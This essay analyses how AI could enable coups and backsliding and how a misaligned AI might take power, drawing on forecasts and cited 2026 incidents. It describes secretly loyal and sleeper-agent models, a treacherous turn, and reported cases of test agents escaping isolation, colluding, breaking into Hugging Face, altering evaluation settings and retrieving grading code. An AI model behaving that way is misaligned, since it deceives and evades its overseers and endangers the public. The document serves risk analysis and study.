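Developers might train army robots to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. A robot that follows the letter of the law might then accept a legal pretext that human soldiers would often recognize as absurd, especially if its operators give it false information about recent events.

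A *secretly loyal* AI system appears to serve its employer while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the executive could order one generation to build the loyalty into the next, and so on until an army buys one of the descendants. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But a coup would require more than a few preset misbehaviours, because the system would have to pursue the interests of whoever it serves in situations nobody had foreseen.

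Outsiders may be better able to detect such a loyalty if they can see the model's training data. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

The remaining risk factor is *exclusive access*, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Many researchers inside a company currently need the best models for their work. If AI took over that work, they would no longer need access, and an executive could keep an unrestricted version, citing security or productivity.

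Access could also become more unequal between companies. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A competitor four months behind the leader would then be behind by the equivalent of three years. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a competitor with a ninth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in two years. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups training near-frontier models has grown. Their case for extreme concentration therefore depends mostly on a sudden acceleration, or on a government merging the leading projects into one.

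The three risk factors can reinforce one another, but they are not equally useful to a plotter. Davidson told AXRP that loyal AI throughout the army and government could be enough by itself to seize power. Exclusive access alone is a less certain route, and a plotter would most obviously use it to work out how to get loyal systems installed. Davidson also expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at mathematics or programming, because developers can check a proof automatically but can't easily check whether a political plan would have worked.

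### Routes through the armed forces

A small force can take over a country if the rest of the army stays out of the way. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and Davidson and colleagues cite a 1981 coup in Ghana that needed only ten soldiers. The same could happen with AI systems before an army is fully automated. Davidson suggested to AXRP that a tenth of the military's AI systems might be enough if the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

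Davidson and colleagues describe four ways in which someone could get hold of such a force:

- **A flawed chain of command:** the army openly buys systems that give one person's orders too much weight.
- **Hidden loyalty:** the systems pass the army's tests but answer to someone outside the chain of command.
- **Hacking:** a group with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else disables some systems and takes over others.
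- **A secret build-up:** a leader or company uses automated research and factories to create a separate force.

The first three can't work until the army has deployed autonomous systems widely. The fourth doesn't depend on the army's choices, but it needs factories, materials and a good deal of secrecy. In the past, anyone raising a private army had to employ many people for a long time, so a state could usually notice and stop them. With automation, fewer people would be in a position to report it.

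Fewer accomplices would also help an ordinary plot. In the earlier example of a plot that any recruit might betray, cutting recruits from 50 to three would raise the chance of secrecy from about 22 percent to 91 percent. But an AI-enabled plot also has to get past people who never joined it, such as the engineers who test the systems and the officials who buy them.

Successful coups already take only hours, so AI would not make the seizure itself much faster. It would mainly change the preparation. Plotters would spend less time winning over officers, but they might have to wait years for an army to replace those officers with machines.

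### Faster backsliding

An elected leader could benefit from AI long before any robots exist. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Suppose a tax authority can audit one charity in a hundred. With cheap AI labour it could audit them all, and a president could then prosecute only the critics without changing any law. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could replace officials who question orders, which would be especially dangerous in bodies meant to check the executive, such as an electoral commission.

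AI advisers could also look for gaps in constitutional safeguards, test campaign messages and plan which institution to weaken next. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could give would-be autocrats resources for "autocratic legalism", the use of formally legal steps to weaken democracy. Opponents could ask similar systems for advice, so the leader gains most if opponents only have access to worse ones.

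Some effects would be indirect. Rulers who live off oil revenue tend to be less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers, and Davidson and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect. Mass unemployment or an international crisis could make voters more willing to accept emergency powers. These changes would make backsliding more likely, but it's unclear how much they would speed it up.

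### Which delays AI could remove

The table lists the main steps of a consolidation, the work that sufficiently capable AI could do in each, and the delays that would remain.

| Step | Historical delay | What AI could remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting supporters | Much longer than the coup itself; nearly a quarter of recorded coup events never got past conspiracy | Most accomplices, once loyal systems do their jobs | Engineers, suppliers and others with access |
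| Staffing the state | Years; in Hungary, eight from Orbán's return to breakdown | The search for loyal and competent officials | Procurement, testing and installation |
| Finding legal openings | 23 months before Bukele could replace El Salvador's top judges; 19 months from Fujimori's self-coup to a new constitution | Legal research and drafting | Legislative majorities, court proceedings and referendums |
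| Controlling information | Decades for China's surveillance state | Clerks who read, censor and write | Equipment, private conversations and opponents' own AI |
| Commanding force | Hours once a coup starts, but years to build reliable units | Officers who stall or refuse | Building robots, and forces the ruler doesn't control |
| Surviving elections | One vote every few years | Campaign staff, and soldiers needed to enforce a cancellation | The election date, unless the ruler can safely ignore it |

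**Election dates.** Even if AI had drafted every document in an afternoon, Bukele would still have had to wait for the legislative election. He could have moved sooner only if AI had helped him win over the existing deputies or force them out. A ruler with a loyal robot army might not need a majority, so automating force, unlike automating paperwork, could remove several of the other delays at once.

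**Court proceedings.** AI can write orders much faster than judges can hear challenges to them. Suppose a country's courts can decide 50 challenges a month, and an administration starts producing enough orders to provoke 100. After a year, 600 cases are waiting, and a new one takes twelve months to reach a judge. Opponents could use AI to file sooner, but their cases would still have to wait. This delay helps a ruler who can act before the courts decide, though it holds back one who needs their approval first. Judges can still block the most damaging orders within days, as American courts have done, provided the government obeys them.

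Armies buy equipment slowly, and software can't replace a soldier without a machine to run on. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. They add that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task. If an army had 400,000 soldiers and factories produced 10,000 suitable robots a month, replacing every soldier would take 40 months, but replacing a tenth would take four. Estimates of this delay therefore depend heavily on how small a force could seize power.

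**Rivals with similar AI.** Feldstein and Joshi stress that activists can use AI too. That would reduce the advantage of exclusive access but do much less against AI's singular loyalty to a leader. As Davidson told AXRP, opponents can't load their own software onto government-owned robots, and an excellent AI adviser doesn't give them the legal authority to issue permits or command police. Good advice would help them most while courts, elections and human officials still had power.

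### The trade-off between loyalty and competence

Autocrats have long had trouble staffing their governments. A talented general can win a war but can also lead a coup, so many dictators prefer mediocre people who owe them everything, and their governments perform badly. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that AI seems to offer dictators two ways around this problem. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) summarises and extends the argument.

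A dictator can use AI to monitor subordinates. China's Zero Trust system looked for signs of corruption, such as embezzlement or favours to relatives, by cross-checking records from over 150 state databases, and it flagged 8,700 officials. Human informants may denounce rivals or protect friends, but the system didn't depend on them. Yet local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Rulers depend on officials to install such systems, and those officials have good reason to obstruct them.

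The same monitoring could expose people who resist quietly. Nagawa (2026) writes in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that bureaucrats have long protected democracy by stalling, leaking and refusing to cooperate, and warns that AI surveillance could help autocrats root them out. An official who can no longer delay an order unnoticed must either obey it or refuse openly, which is much more dangerous than stalling.

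The other option is *substitution*, which means replacing the subordinates with AI. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters aren't real people, and was pleased that they need no salary and can't be arrested. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions, and officials often miss such deadlines, but the statements show that governments find substitution attractive.

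Gunitsky and Schneier expect the plan to create a new version of the old problem, because engineers must build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who were supposed to protect emperors but ended up selling the throne. Suppose a ministry replaces 10,000 clerks with software that 20 engineers maintain. One disloyal engineer could do more damage than a clerk who loses a file, for example by delaying every warning of a revolt, perhaps without anyone in the palace noticing. When technology workers began to leave Russia in 2022, the government tried to keep them with draft deferments, subsidised mortgages and tax breaks for their employers.

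Most autocracies would also depend on foreigners, because they can't build the most advanced AI themselves. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the giant data centre on which the Emirates' plans rely. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A ruler whose civil service ran on those models would have had no working civil service for weeks. Gunitsky points out, though, that rulers have long used foreign guards to protect themselves against coups, because foreigners have few ties to local rivals.

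Gunitsky and Davidson and colleagues disagree mostly about how advanced the AI is. Gunitsky assumes that AI systems won't be able to run themselves for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent researcher who believes they soon will. If AI could maintain and improve other AI, the ruler could dismiss the engineers too. The ruler would then have to trust systems whose loyalty nobody in the regime could check, and whose makers might have hidden other loyalties in them. Until then, a regime that rapidly automates will no longer depend on thousands of people who might refuse an order, but will give a few others much more power to betray the regime.

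### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If suppliers have this much power, they might use it to stop a government from misusing AI. A dispute in the United States tested this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

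Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

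In August a federal court in California had reached a different result, finding that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The company argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped a required chance to respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had overturned panel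 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So far, Anthropic has been able to refuse its consent but not to restrict the government. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contracts would constrain leaders because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own, but Hegseth could exclude the supplier and look for another. A contractual limit binds a government only if every company with good enough AI insists on it, and the dispute has made insisting riskier. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

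A refusal can still delay a government. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for the removal, which gives a rough idea of how long it can take to replace an AI supplier. Going to court didn't add much to that, as the 180 days ended on 2 September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

The dispute is an imperfect test, because the Pentagon demanded only lawful uses and the case did not involve a plan to seize power. The Pentagon can also reasonably argue that elected governments and legislatures, rather than a private company, should decide how a country defends itself. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That concern resembles the one about secret loyalties, since a supplier that could make military AI refuse an illegal order might also be able to make it refuse a legal one.

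### Presidents and company executives

Heads of government and company executives start with different advantages. A president already has legal authority over the army and the civil service, and can publicly demand loyal AI. Davidson told AXRP that a president might even have the law on their side, because the US Constitution, though clearly meant to limit personal control of the military, does not mention robots. A president usually lacks exclusive access to the best AI, and getting it would take a major intervention in the industry. An executive at a leading AI company has that access by default, but has no authority over soldiers.

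The executive therefore has to work in secret, which Davidson considers much harder technically. Records of the training data might survive, and employees might run tests that the executive didn't expect. Someone could also discover the hidden loyalty five years later by examining a stored copy of the model with a better method. The executive might not know until very late whether the plan could work.

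Making an army's AI systems loyal would be even harder than making a chatbot loyal. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems to control different weapons, and the company's model would have to influence their design without contractors noticing. Military security staff already look for foreign tampering, and the same checks might reveal tampering by an executive. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that at least some officials would distrust a supplier's influence.

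Company-led seizures of power have little precedent. Davidson mentions an American fruit company that helped bring about a coup in a poorer country, but knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to overthrow its own government. Arms manufacturers have always needed the army's soldiers to operate their weapons, and most armies buy from several manufacturers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if a single AI company became dominant, the army would no longer have several suppliers.

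A head of government can begin seizing power now, with weak AI or none, and add better systems as they appear. Autocrats already in power have completed much of the process. In a democracy, however, a leader who proceeds openly gives courts, voters and officials repeated chances to respond. A company executive would have to wait for much more capable AI and either an automated army or a large industrial base, but might then skip the slow stages and go straight to the decisive one.

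Until then, the state has the advantage. It can exclude a company from contracts or, as in June 2026, use export controls to make it switch off its best models. Breaking up a company that has grown too powerful is much slower. Davidson and colleagues note that complex competition cases often take many years, and if AI progress accelerated sharply, a company could change radically before the first judgment.

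A government worried about a company using AI to seize power might bring the leading AI projects under its own control. That would make such a seizure harder, but it would also give the head of government exclusive access to those projects, which presidents now lack.

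## How soon a misaligned AI could take power

For an AI to take power without a human plotter, it must be capable enough, have a misaligned aim, get an opportunity to act on that aim, and then be able to keep control. By late 2026, AI systems had broken out of test environments in ways their developers never intended, but none had come close to lasting control. Their capability was rising fast, and most published forecasts cover only capability.

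### How much AI research AI does

Forecasters pay special attention to AI research because AI that builds better AI could make every other capability arrive sooner. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and is based on ratings by the company's own models. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the research but did none of it fully autonomously.

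When AI does a larger share of the work, the work doesn't speed up proportionally. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code takes three quarters of a project's time and reviewing it takes the rest, an AI that wrote the code instantly would make the project only four times as fast (1 ÷ 0.25) unless review also sped up.

The most detailed evidence on speed is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times),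 as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check its reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, considered how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for this to be true. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the two sources of progress, computing power and better software. To take a simple case, suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, without adding computing power any faster, means that software must contribute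 three. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

and tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Because each further improvement is harder to find, Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The match is a weak check because it relies on staff estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

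Another, less dramatic explanation of the doubling is a one-off boost from training models to work through problems at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained this way. Nobody credited that speedup to AIs doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's progress doubled about a year later and may have got the same boost. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

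A one-off boost would leave progress fast but steady in 2027, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should make progress faster still. A year of data from one company can't show which explanation is right, but the redacted evidence might.

### Faster pretraining

OpenAI's data show a larger acceleration on a narrower measure. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. *Perplexity* expresses the same thing as a number of options, so a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely continuations.

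In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the perplexity of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent. The data for the faster decline cover less than a year.

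Much of the bend in the curve may come from a backlog of research clearing. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In that case the curve would bend sharply even if humans had done all the research, and it should flatten again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The article calls this unlikely but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data.

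Loss also doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though they came out nearly three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sudden improvement in loss is a reason to expect stronger models, but we can't use it to tell when a model will be dangerous.

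### Where models still fall short

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent when staff graded the work by hand, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

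AI's research judgement seems to be improving, though from a modest level. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement about what to do next 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

Models can also complete longer tasks, which METR measures by how long a person would need to do them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. The Next Web reports that the length of tasks models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours in a little over 13 months.

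Progress has been less even than such a trend suggests. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one of them, based on a test called WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work.

An AI wouldn't need every skill of a good employee to take power, and a model can be excellent at hacking while writing mediocre reports. But to gain power and keep it, the AI would have to plan for months or years against opponents who adapt, with no test to show whether the plan was working. That is more like the open-ended research where models did badly than the programming where they do well.

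### Forecasts and what they forecast

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, an AI company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. AI then takes over the research, and superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives around the end of the year. The scenario is one plausible path, and its authors' median dates were somewhat later.

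In December 2025 the project released a new model that predicted coding would be fully automated several years later than its earlier model had. Events in 2026 suggested shorter timelines. Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the original scenario. Cotra thinks METR's findings naively imply much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected, including the *AI 2027* team.

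Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures for AI-led research. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

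| Forecaster | Made in | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027, in the scenario |
| Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research | By mid-2027 |
| Todd | November 2026 | Near-full automation of that research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence, on a naive extrapolation | Within a year |
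| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | 20 percent chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. Someone could consistently expect AI to automate AI research in 2028 and the rest of the economy in 2040. Erdil's two figures are also consistent, since a median of 2040 is compatible with a one in five chance of something much faster.

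The people in the table disagree most about what happens after AI takes over AI research. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI at an accelerating pace. If the first round of improvement takes ten months and each later round takes a fifth less time than the one before (8 months, then 6.4, and so on), any number of rounds would fit into 50 months. If each round instead takes a fifth longer, progress continues but keeps slowing.

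In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings made him expect automation much sooner but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion. If extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as tight a limit as some economists believed. It could still become one later, when AI researchers have far more ideas than they can test. Some improvements may also show up only in larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if computing power stopped growing.

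### What six weeks' delay changes

These forecasts depend partly on what AI companies decide to do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

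In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the 42-day training delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or around 6 percent of the delay. One likely reason the effect is so small is that researchers keep working when a training run stops. As Lorica notes, Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Competitors can also carry on as before.

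Whatever its effect on the date, the delay might still be useful if Anthropic spends the six weeks fixing a serious security weakness. Pachocki has proposed a different kind of pause. According to Kaplan, each company would commit not to pass a certain level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, so the length of the pause would depend on progress in safety.

### The break-ins of 2026

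A capable AI would do little harm without a misaligned aim and an opportunity to act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

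OpenAI reported that a second breach, on 19 July, hit its own research computers. Five agents built on other agents' work to gain access, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment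 in these four incidents. British government testers reported a separate incident, which the four do not include.

The models were trying to get good results on tests that asked them to hack. That is a narrow aim, and none of this looks like a bid for lasting power. Cybersecurity tests will also turn up more break-ins than ordinary work does. The models in Anthropic's cases had been given false information about where they were, so people were responsible for a good part of the failure. Both companies still controlled the models afterwards and could change or withdraw them.

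The OpenAI case is more worrying as evidence about the opportunities a misaligned AI might have. Isolation failed, and hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody had asked them to do. A system with a more ambitious aim could have exploited the same failure. Cotra nevertheless considers the speed-up in AI research a much stronger reason to revise estimates of AI risk than the Hugging Face attack, presumably because the speed-up affects how capable the next such system will be.

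Opportunities are also becoming more common as companies use more agents. KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screened every action before the agents carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions. Many of these were probably harmless mistakes. The number of harmful actions the software let through is more important, but it can't be worked out from the number blocked.

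It is harder to say when a misaligned aim that would outlast a single task might arise. Grey and Segerie describe the "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training and reveals different priorities only once it is deployed and capable enough. If that can happen, the aim might form years before anyone notices it. The systems that investigators found in the 2026 incidents made little effort to hide, so the incidents can't show whether a more careful system exists. They do show that training had not reliably prevented models from breaking rules to reach a goal.

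### Days, years or decades

A capable, misaligned AI system with an opportunity to take power could still fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step towards a permanent loss of human control must be justified separately, from the first failure through its spread to the failure of every attempt at recovery. Evidence that an AI system can break into a computer supports only an early step.

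A takeover within days would require an AI so far ahead in hacking, persuasion or weapons design that it could disable its opponents before they organised. It would probably have prepared in secret, as coup plotters do, so only the visible part would take days. The AI would also need a way to keep its computers running afterwards. Power stations, chip factories and data centres still depend on large numbers of people, and an AI that killed or alienated those people too early would soon fail along with its hardware.

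A takeover could take years if the system instead built up its own industry or persuaded people to build one for it. Suppose it starts with 10,000 robots that can make more robots and needs ten million before it can do without human workers. That takes ten doublings, or ten months if the number doubles every month and ten years if it doubles every year. *AI 2027* describes something like this. In the darker of its two endings, people hand more and more of the economy and the military to misaligned systems that appear helpful. The systems kill most of humanity in 2030, more than two years after they become superintelligent, but people lose any realistic chance of stopping them well before then.

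Loss of control might also take decades and involve no attack. Governments and companies could delegate one decision after another to AI because it performs better, until nobody has the skill or the authority to take the decisions back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats this gradual loss as a separate danger from a sudden one. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people are still in control, however much work they have delegated, as long as they can replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

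Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the case for a timeline of decades, based on how slowly societies adopt new technology. It distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and spreading that product through an economy. The last step depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around them. Hospitals, power companies and armies have further reasons to be slow, since mistakes there can kill.

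Cost could also delay adoption. If the first AI system able to do a job costs 100 times as much as the employee doing it, and its price falls tenfold a year, employers will have no financial reason to switch for two years. The law can also cause delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which predicts that AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, mentions a meeting on emergency approval of a COVID vaccine. The meeting was held almost a month after the trial results, possibly because American law requires at least 15 days' notice, which faster research would not have shortened. The paper also predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments.

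The slow adoption of AI gives less protection against a system that can gain access without permission, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's systems. The companies that develop AI are also the quickest to use it, so the most capable systems get wide access to those companies' computers long before a hospital or a power company installs them. An escape or a cyberattack could therefore come early. Lasting control would probably take longer, since a system trying to control power stations, factories and soldiers must either wait for people to connect AI to them or find another way to control them.

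A takeover could therefore plausibly be faster the later it begins. If a system went rogue in 2027, humans would still do most of the world's work, and they could shut down data centres, though this would cause great disruption. By 2040, robots might run the factories and AI might be part of the chain of command, so a rogue system of the same ability could take control in days of what others had spent years automating. The same automation would also help a human who wanted to seize power.

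### From capability to takeover

A forecast of AI capability sets an upper limit on the chance of a takeover but doesn't give the chance itself. On Erdil's view, a takeover that depends on an intelligence explosion before 2029 is at most 20 percent likely. If, for illustration, one explosion in four led to a takeover, the chance would be 5 percent, and the takeover might not be complete until well after 2029. Even if Patel is right that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, a takeover won't necessarily follow, because developers might solve misalignment or keep the systems under control.

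People who estimate the final outcome usually give the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated it at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). His job gives him an unusually close view of how the models behave, but the figure is a judgement, with no record of past cases to test it against.

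Extinction is also different from a takeover. Misaligned AI could take power and leave people alive, and extinction could result from people misusing AI that does what they want. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs an additional explanation, because people live across the world in very different circumstances, and a disaster that destroyed most governments would not necessarily kill everyone.

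Hubinger's estimate doesn't show when in the decade the danger would arise. But Hubinger judges current models low-risk, which implies that most of the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet.

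## Which could come first: a worked comparison

Misaligned AI able to take power may not exist yet, while elected leaders are already dismantling democracies with ordinary tools. That doesn't settle which danger would finish first. The time until each is complete has three parts:

completion time = arrival + deployment + execution

*Arrival* is the time until AI with the necessary capability exists. *Deployment* is the time it then takes to get that AI into places that matter, such as an army, a ministry or a cloud company's computers. *Execution* is the time from the first move against the institutions in the way until control is lasting. For a human ruler, lasting control means entrenchment. The years in this table are invented.

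| Route | Arrival | Deployment | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backsliding without advanced AI | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| AI-enabled coup | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| AI takeover | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Backsliding starts first in this example but finishes last. The order could easily change. If the army installed its robots in two years instead of four, the coup would take seven years and finish before the AI takeover.

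AI deployment is hard to predict because AI itself may speed it up. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that one reason companies adopt computers slowly is that they have to hire specialists to run them. It argues that sufficiently general AI could do that work itself and start the day after a customer signed the contract. It treats regulation as a very strong counterargument.

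Plotters also have to carry out the coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which analyses how a state could lose control of critical AI infrastructure, treats that loss as making a coup possible, not as a coup in itself. "Political power is not stored in a data centre," it notes. Plotters still need officials and armed units to comply, or machines that can replace them.

### What the head start is worth

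Baturo and Tolstrup counted an average of almost five takeovers a year between 1918 and 2019, spread across 132 countries. If a takeover of any country counted, people would be practically certain to carry one out before a rogue AI did. The comparison is only interesting for a particular country, especially one with leading AI companies, so the calculations below are for one such country.

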